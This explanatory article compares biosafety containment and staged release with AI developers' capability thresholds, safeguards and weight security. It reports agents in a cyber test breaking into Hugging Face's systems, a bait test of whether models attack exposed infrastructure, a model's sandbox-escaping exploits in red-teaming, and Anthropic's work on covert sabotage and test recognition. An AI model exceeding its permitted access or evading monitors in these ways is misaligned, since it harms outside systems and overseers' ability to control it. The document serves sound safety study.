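# Biosafety-style containment, staged testing and gated deployment of AI models

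## How biosafety contains organisms and releases them in steps

Biosafety is the set of practices, equipment and building features that laboratories use to keep dangerous organisms from infecting staff or escaping. Its central rule is that more hazardous work requires stricter safeguards. Related rules allow organisms intended for release, such as genetically modified crops, to be released only in stages. Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adapted both ideas to their frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. They tighten safeguards as a model's abilities grow, test the model under increasing exposure, and release it to one group of users after another. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, and in 2026 lawmakers began to propose public rules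 along similar lines. The biological rules are more specific than the borrowed names suggest, and some of those details matter for the comparison.

### Barriers and biosafety levels

Laboratories contain microbes with primary barriers, secondary barriers and work practices. Primary barriers separate the microbe from the person handling it. The most common is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated and partly enclosed workbench that draws air away from the worker and filters it. Others include sealed cups that hold samples in a centrifuge, and the gloves, respirators and full-body suits that workers wear. Secondary barriers are features of the building that protect people outside the laboratory. They include airlocks or paired doors, ventilation that keeps air flowing from the corridor into the laboratory, filters on the exhaust, and an autoclave, which sterilises waste with steam. Work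 practices include rules about who may enter, how to handle needles and what to do after a spill.

A biosafety level (BSL) is a standard combination of all these. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define the levels in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. There are four levels, and each builds on the one below.

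BSL-1 is for organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as the harmless strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that students grow in class. The work requires only a bench, a sink, a coat and gloves, with eye and face protection as needed. No primary barrier is necessary, according to North Dakota State University's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, a chart from the manual's fifth edition.

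BSL-2 is for organisms, such as *Salmonella*, that cause human disease but mostly reach people through the mouth, a needle-stick or a splash in the eye. *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria Based on Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a checklist from the same edition, lists three differences from BSL-1. Staff have specific training with pathogens and work under scientists competent in handling them. The laboratory restricts access during work. Staff use a cabinet or similar device for any procedure that might create splashes or an aerosol (a mist of droplets fine enough to inhale).

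BSL-3 applies to organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Under Florida State University's *BSL-3 Criteria*, staff handle all infectious material inside cabinets or other containment devices, or in suitable protective clothing, and the laboratory has special engineering features. These are mainly secondary barriers: two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, and exhaust that does not return to other rooms.

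BSL-4 is for viruses like Marburg, which causes a severe haemorrhagic fever. It aims to isolate workers completely from infectious aerosols. According to Florida State University's *BSL 4*, workers usually use either a Class III cabinet, which is a gas-tight box with built-in gloves, or a full-body suit with its own air supply. The suit's internal pressure is higher than the room's, so air leaks outward through any tear. The laboratory is generally in a separate building or a completely isolated zone with its own specialised ventilation.

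Biosafety laboratories use layered containment, which means several barriers are arranged so that one failure does not release the hazard. For example, if a cabinet fan stops in a BSL-3 laboratory, the room's inward airflow still keeps the contaminated air inside.

### Why one organism can call for two levels

The four levels describe laboratories and the work in them. A separate scale, the risk group, describes organisms and also runs from 1 to 4. Experts assign an organism to a risk group based on how ill it makes people, how many of them die, how small a dose infects, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* puts baker's yeast in group 1, *Salmonella* in group 2, the tuberculosis bacterium in group 3 and Ebola virus in group 4.

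An organism's risk group number often matches the biosafety level of the work, so work with a group 3 organism is often done at BSL-3. But the two can differ. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains the draft of a new national biosafety policy, calls the scales "related but not equivalent". The assessment starts with the risk group, but the level also depends on what the scientist plans to do.

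Anthrax shows the difference. The disease is caused by *Bacillus anthracis*, a bacterium that forms tough spores. The manual's sixth edition gives two levels for it in *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements*. A hospital laboratory that receives a patient's blood and starts a first culture from it can work at BSL-2. Once the staff suspect anthrax, the manual recommends BSL-3 for further culture and analysis. It also recommends BSL-3 for growing the bacterium in production quantities or high concentrations, screening suspicious powders, or doing anything likely to put it into the air. The level for the same organism therefore depends on the amount present and the chance that somebody inhales it, which matters because the median lethal dose by inhalation is probably between 2,500 and 55,000 spores.

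The recommendations for whooping cough bacteria are similar, with BSL-2 for ordinary cultures and BSL-3 for production. They are stricter for *Brucella*, a livestock bacterium that has infected laboratory workers who sniffed their culture plates. Routine clinical specimens can be handled at BSL-2, but every manipulation of a pathogenic culture calls for BSL-3. Each laboratory still has to make its own assessment, because these recommendations cannot fully allow for the size of a sample, a change in virulence or new resistance to drugs.

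For a genetically modified organism, the assessment under the NIH draft starts with the parent organism and then considers how the modification changes it. A weakened strain may justify a lower containment level, and a change that helps a virus spread may require a higher one. If a construct combines sequences from several organisms, assessors must consider the highest risk group among the sources and assume at first that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. They must also consider that the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts. An organism is not considered harmless just because it appears on no list. If it is new, emerging or able to jump from animals to people, and the manual gives neither a risk group nor a containment level for it, NIH must set the containment before work begins.

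An organism's risk group can also change as knowledge does. The University of Maine's *Biosafety NIH Revisions* (2024) reports that NIH moved West Nile virus to group 2 in September 2024, but the St. Olaf chart still lists it in group 3.

### From Asilomar to the manual

Sorting germs into four classes is a practice older than genetic engineering. A federal booklet graded infectious agents by hazard from 1969, and some laboratories used it as a general reference, but it did not describe in detail the techniques and equipment that each class required.

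The pressure for formal rules came from recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to do it in the early 1970s. Biologists knew *E. coli* well and handled it constantly, which made it the obvious host for the new molecules but also worried people. One fear, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that dangerous genes inserted into the bacterium might make it a carrier of cancer. Leading researchers voluntarily suspended the work in 1974, and in February 1975 an international group met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how to resume it.

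The participants admitted that the hazards were extremely difficult to evaluate, but agreed that most experiments should proceed behind barriers adequate to contain the new organisms. Protection would be strictest at first, and scientists would adjust it as methods improved and their estimates of the risk changed. They judged a few kinds of experiment too dangerous for any containment then available.

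NIH modeled its 1976 NIH Guidelines on the Asilomar recommendations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The guidelines covered physical and biological containment. Physical containment meant rooms and equipment, graded from P-1 to P-4, which the textbook chapter *Biosafety* describes as the forerunners of today's BSL labels. Biological containment meant altering the organism so that it infects or multiplies poorly, or cannot survive outside the laboratory. For example, using a strain too weak to live in the human gut gives some protection even if a technician carries it out of the laboratory on a sleeve.

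The feared epidemics did not come, and NIH relaxed the rules over the following years. The current guidelines (NIH, 2024) exempt experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain of the species at the centre of the 1970s alarm, and with systems based on yeast or the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with listed exceptions. NIH has also tightened some rules. Its 2024 revision added requirements for organisms with gene drives, which are genetic elements that are inherited more often than ordinary genes and so spread faster through a wild population.

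CDC and NIH published the first edition of their laboratory biosafety manual in 1984, and the current edition is the sixth. The manual has no legal force of its own. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes it as an advisory document whose core principle is risk assessment specific to each protocol, because no single text could list every combination of hazard and remedy. Deborah Wilson, one of the manual's editors, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* that it is advisory because CDC and NIH do not have regulatory authority. The foreword to the fifth edition, CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), acknowledges that legislation has made compliance mandatory in some circumstances, and Wilson noted that other countries have based regulations on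 the manual. Separate federal rules bind anyone who holds certain pathogens. For example, a laboratory must register with the government before it can keep anthrax bacteria.

### The institutional biosafety committee

In the United States, biosafety rules are applied to particular experiments mostly by the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), a panel that each research institution sets up to review its own work. More hazardous experiments get more review. Under the current NIH Guidelines, the riskiest experiments need approval from both NIH and the committee. A large middle group needs the committee's approval before it starts. Some lower-risk work may begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and exempt work needs neither approval nor notice.

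The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would replace those guidelines and extend the committee's oversight from genetically modified material to biohazards in general, including natural pathogens and toxins. NIH accepted comments until October 19. The draft is the most detailed description of what such a committee should do.

The committee has at least five members, and at least two of them must have no other tie to the institution, so that they can represent the surrounding community. A member with a stake in a project may supply information about it but may not take part in the decision. The researcher makes an initial risk assessment and proposes the containment. The committee then makes its own assessment, reviews the facilities, procedures and training, and sets the containment level. Its approval lasts at most three years, and the researcher must return to the committee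 before making any change to the experiment that might affect the original assessment. The committee may always require more containment than NIH does, but it needs NIH's authorisation to accept less for organisms in risk groups 3 and 4.

Much of the draft concerns accidents and equipment failures. Under the draft, institutions must notify NIH of a confirmed or potential laboratory infection, or a loss of containment that could endanger the community, within 24 hours or as soon as they learn of it, and submit a full report within 30 days. BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories must also report equipment failures that might have led to a release, even when the backup systems worked, and these harmless failures still give information about future ones. For near-misses, the draft provides a confidential channel to a national analysis centre, and NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement so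 long as nothing reached the environment and nobody was infected. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) explains that committees must already publish their approved minutes for meetings from June 2025 onward. The draft would extend this duty to incident reports.

The arrangement has two limits. First, the committee belongs to the institution whose research it reviews, and its inside members can outvote the outside ones. Second, its authority depends on NIH funding. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* specifies that the current guidelines cover all recombinant research at an institution that receives NIH support for such work, whoever pays for the individual project. The draft would cover any institution with any NIH funding. Neither covers a private company that takes no NIH funding, and the draft only encourages such organizations to follow it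 voluntarily.

### Release in steps

Biosafety committees and cabinets are meant to keep organisms contained. A plant breeder with a modified maize variety eventually needs to release it, because the maize is useless until farmers can sow it in open fields. Laws on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) therefore distinguish contained use from deliberate release. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020) associates contained use with laboratories, animal facilities and greenhouses.

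The European Union's main law on such releases is *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001). It defines a deliberate release as the intentional introduction of an organism into the environment without specific containment measures to limit its contact with people and nature. The preamble explains the need for caution: living organisms, whether released in large or small numbers, may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and the effects may be irreversible.

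Under the "step by step" principle, "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually". The developer may move on "only if evaluation of the earlier steps" shows that the next step can be taken with regard to human health and the environment.

The maize breeder might start by inserting a gene for insect resistance into plant cells in a laboratory and checking that it works and that the plant makes no unexpected toxin. The plants would then grow in a greenhouse, where glass and filters keep the pollen in and the breeder can see how a whole plant behaves over a season. If nothing troubling turns up, the breeder would run a small field trial, perhaps at a distance from other maize, to look for effects that a greenhouse can't reveal, such as pollen reaching neighbouring crops or harmless insects dying. Larger trials in several climates would follow, and then the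 maize would go to market. Along the way, containment loosens and the number of plants grows, and the breeder has to justify each step with the results so far, rather than with elapsed time or personal confidence.

A field trial is itself a release, so the experiment meant to establish safety exposes the environment to some of the risk. This is unavoidable because evidence about an ecosystem has to come from an ecosystem. The European rule allows the exposure but keeps it small. No GMO intended for deliberate release may go on the market without satisfactory field testing, at the research stage, in ecosystems that its use could affect.

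The principle appears in the directive's preamble, while the binding duties are in the articles, which set separate procedures for research releases and for placing products on the market. In both cases, the developer must first carry out an environmental risk assessment and submit it to the national authority with a technical dossier and an emergency plan. The authority, rather than the developer, decides whether the next step can go ahead. No release may take place without its consent, which it is to give only once satisfied that the release will be safe.

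Oversight continues after market approval. The first consent runs for a fixed period, and the developer must have a plan to monitor for delayed and unforeseen effects. If somebody releases a GMO without authorisation, the member state must ensure that the release stops, start remedial action if necessary and inform the public. The directive is weaker on recall. Its preamble states only that "means should be sought" to control or retrieve organisms in the event of severe risk. A legislature perhaps cannot require more, because pollen is hard to retrieve.

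American policy also treats the two subjects separately. The NIH draft covers work inside BSL-1 to BSL-4 facilities but not field releases.

### How an AI model comes into use

An AI model's life cycle has roughly comparable stages. The model starts as a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, computers in a data centre run the function on vast amounts of text, images and other material, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Engineers then train the model further on instructions, conversations and tasks such as programming, rewarding the results they want. They choose the data and the rewards but do not program each ability individually, so they often learn what a model can do only by testing it. This is one reason the biologists' practice of assessing a hazard before choosing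 safeguards appealed to them.

Developers start testing a model during training, on saved copies of its weights, and continue afterwards. Some tests measure ordinary usefulness, while dangerous-capability evaluations check whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by giving expert guidance on a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Many current models act as agents, which run programs, open files and browse websites to complete a task. Developers usually test such a model in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

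A company's staff often use a model before the public does, and some models are never released. A model deployed internally does real work, such as writing the company's software or running experiments for its researchers, though this is easy to mistake for more testing. It may also have access to valuable systems, including those that the company will use to train the next model.

Developers release models to outsiders in two main ways. Usually the company keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The company can then widen access in stages, filter requests, watch for misuse, offer some abilities only to vetted customers, and withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and retrain it, possibly removing its safeguards. The developer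 has no reliable way to recall copies once they have spread.

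## Matching safeguards to how dangerous a model is

A laboratory can look up the recommended safeguards for *Salmonella*, but an AI developer has no such list for a model it has just trained. Several companies therefore use if-then commitments. A company commits in advance that if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help substantially with making a biological weapon, then specified safeguards must be in place before the company develops the model further or releases it. The company tests each new model to find out whether it has passed the threshold.

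### The AI Safety Levels of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on September 19, 2023, a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. It drew on work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and by ARC Evals, an evaluation group since renamed METR. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

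Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each adding to the requirements of the level below. It treated the danger of possessing a model separately from the danger of using it, because a thief could steal weights that the company had never released, or a model could escape during internal use. Each level therefore had one set of measures for holding the weights and another for using the model.

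| Level | What the model can do | To hold the weights | To use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to help in practice | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse |
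| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself and acting autonomously | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that makes theft expensive even for states | Strong misuse prevention; release only if expert red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2. To decide whether a model raised the risk of misuse, it would compare the model with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of that baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. When judging whether a model met the threshold, it also counted any ability that further training could add for less than 1% of the original training cost.

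In the policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, delay their release, or both if its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. To get enough warning, it planned to test models every three months and to set the warning level well below the threshold, with a sixfold margin for further scaling. In October 2024, according to Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), the company reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

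Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that the higher ASLs were for models nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist. It therefore defined only the levels it could foresee and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

### Which part is the risk group

Biosafety sorts pathogens into risk groups and containment measures into biosafety levels, but Anthropic at first used one name for both a model's danger and its safeguards. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic explained that "ASL-3" referred primarily to a set of safety measures, as "BSL-3" does, but that a model whose abilities called for those measures could loosely be called an "ASL-3 model".

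Version 2.0, in October 2024, separated the two by using capability thresholds to describe the model, as risk groups do for pathogens, and ASLs to describe only the safeguards, as biosafety levels do. Anthropic also divided ASL-3 into a security standard for protecting the weights and a deployment standard for preventing misuse. A given threshold could require either.

The new version also took account of how people would use a model. A model open to everyone still had to pass intensive red-teaming, but Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring for safety testing, internal use and sufficiently trusted customers. Biosafety rules for anthrax are similar, in that the containment level depends on the work as well as the organism.

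The comparison is weaker on evidence. An organism's risk group usually rests on a record of real infections. A new model has no such record, so the company has to use tests to estimate how much harm it could do.

### ASL-3 takes effect

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. This was a precaution, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. The deployment standard was aimed mainly at people with relatively modest resources and expertise who might seek such weapons.

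The updates page describes the layered containment that Anthropic had planned the previous autumn. If someone asks for help growing a dangerous virus, access controls first determine which safeguards apply, because a vetted safety tester may need looser ones than the public. Classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise dangerous content, then check the request and the answer as it is written, and can block either. In a slower check afterwards, a model that is cheap to run scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The last layer deals with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request to get it past the safeguards. When Anthropic finds a new one, it patches the weakness and retrains the classifiers.

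For the security standard, Anthropic planned to make access to the weights temporary and require more than one person to approve it. Staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weight files would serve as bait for intruders.

That same month Anthropic narrowed the standard. Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, no longer required security against any sophisticated insider, whereas earlier versions had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was a likelier route to that than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable for that threat. Still, Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it first had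 to meet it. It needed no outside permission to do so, whereas a biosafety committee that wants to accept less containment for a group 3 organism has to ask NIH.

### High and Critical

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use. The Critical requirements largely overlap with Anthropic's measures for holding the weights, since both apply to a model that has never left the company.

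Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. Each marks an ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Despite the name, these levels are roughly comparable to OpenAI's High threshold. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a relevant level needs a safety case before its external launch, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe enough. For advanced abilities in machine-learning research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use.

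OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical designation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this was the first such designation for any model.

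A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

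OpenAI began with a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra prepared a file that, when opened in the browser, broke out of the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

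The evidence is strong but not conclusive by itself, because the condition refers to "many" critical systems and the examples OpenAI published come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing the results together. That approach is defensible, since testing the threshold literally would require breaking into a large share of the world's important software.

The designation mattered for development because OpenAI had to guard against the model's own actions as well as its users'. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI paused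 some training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back larger runs for future versions until it had set stricter requirements. It restarted the largest on August 28, four days before it announced the designation.

In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve still got past Astra, so the other layers of safeguards matter. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the break-in. It gave each model very hard or impossible tasks and left the surrounding infrastructure open to attack as bait. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, with Astra's advanced cyber abilities going first to a small group of testers.

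### Why biology is harder to grade

Testers can usually find out quickly whether an exploit works by running it on the target machine. To learn whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, testers would have to know whether a person could complete long, delicate laboratory work with the model but would fail without it, and they can't find this out by having people try to make a real weapon.

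Developers begin with quick tests of knowledge, such as whether the model can answer specialists' questions or spot the mistake in a laboratory procedure. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, so failure is evidence that the risk is low. Passing removes that evidence but does not show that the risk is high, because an attacker still needs materials, manual skill and the patience to repeat failed experiments, which the tests do not measure.

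Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was high either. It supported a large trial of practical laboratory work to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

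Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the doubt. Biologists also start from cautious assumptions about new organisms, but they have time to correct them, as NIH did with the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. AI developers rarely have that time, because they replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But a company that adds safeguards as a precaution, while unsure whether its model is dangerous, can't make that case convincingly.

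The ambiguity also arose outside biology. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic wrote on its updates page that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though the threshold did not require one.

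### From levels to arguments

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which no longer attached a fixed list of safeguards to each future level of ability. One reason it gave was the zone of ambiguity. Another was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing RAND, a research organisation that grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. RAND considers SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

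Competition was central to the new design. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to install safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The company conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

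The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, in version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design and deliver a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the model will not make such an attack significantly more likely, which would probably require security at about SL4, RAND's second-highest security level. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

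The policy replaces the levels with arguments. A list of controls can be checked item by item, but the items may be wrong for a model that nobody had imagined when they were written. A developer making an argument chooses its own measures and has to show why they are enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes this approach to the danger that a model might secretly work against the company. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend) running through all of their behaviour. It also argues that the company would probably catch much of the harm if it were wrong. The limitations it discusses include the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

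A critic can challenge each step of such an argument, which is harder to do with a bare statement that a model meets ASL-3. But Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. The company has dropped the ladder but still uses the term ASL for its existing safeguards, so the phrase "ASL-3 protections" is still current.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also sets non-binding goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and openly grades its progress on them. For example, it aimed to build an internal method by January 1, 2027 that found as many serious jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed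 on October 6, 2026.

Some if-then commitments remain, but they now depend partly on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it cannot. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, so these commitments may seldom lead to a delay.

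The largest change is that Anthropic may now argue that a model adds little to the risk that rivals already impose. In 2023 it excluded other companies' models from the baseline when judging its own. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also acknowledge any significant risk in absolute terms.

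### The charge of a broken promise

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready.

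In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on the company's choices, but says its fundamental design principle is flexibility.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, defends the change. It argues that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop.

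The defence is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to amend the policy. But the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became hard, and Anthropic withdrew it before the situation the company feared had arisen. Anthropic had already dropped another commitment in March 2025, when version 2.1 removed the promise to define the tests for the next level in advance, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Each revision had a plausible reason, but together they show that an if-then commitment gives outsiders limited protection when its author can rewrite it.

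Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it made this explicit in version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, after readers asked for clarification. Later that spring, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page (2026) on December 2.

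### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic applied the new policy to a major threshold, the one for automated research, in November 2026. This threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development, which could bring on all the other dangers sooner. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

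In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Double speed means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress. Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows.

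Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

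On November 10 Anthropic told investors, in a filing that Zinner quotes, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The policy sensibly allows a decision based on expectation, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

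The company's plan at this threshold includes keeping detailed records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats, but no automatic pause. On November 30, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

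### Tiers for training data

All these thresholds apply to a model that already exists or is in training. Biosecurity Data Levels, a 2026 proposal, would apply tiers earlier, to the biological data that models learn from. The reasoning is that a model trained without the most dangerous data may never acquire some of the abilities that developers find hard to measure. For example, data showing which changes make a virus spread more easily between people would need much tighter control than data on the growth of baker's yeast.

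Although the name recalls biosafety levels, sorting data by the harm it could enable is closer to assigning organisms to risk groups. The access controls would correspond to the biosafety levels. This approach avoids some of the ambiguity of testing models, but someone still has to predict which data would teach a dangerous skill. It also works better for new data than for old, because nobody can reliably withdraw a dataset that laboratories around the world have already downloaded.

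## Layered containment of models during training and testing

A developer learns how dangerous a model is only after training has begun, when the weights already exist and the model is running on tasks. Microbiologists handle an unidentified sample behind barriers until they know what it is, and AI developers try to do the same with a new model. Their barriers are meant to stop outsiders from taking the weights and to stop the running model from reaching systems it should not access.

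### Keeping outsiders from the weights

A model's weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the model without the filters and monitoring on the company's servers. RAND's five security levels grade a company's defences by the strongest attacker those defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
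| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is closest to SL3, although it does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. The higher levels also hinder research because they restrict access to the weights, since every person and program that can read them is a possible route for theft.

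The Decoder describes several measures that OpenAI has proposed for the whole industry. Model weights would stay encrypted until they reached a processor with a verified identity, and only authorised processors could decrypt them. AI systems would also be able to run offline, cut off from untrusted networks.

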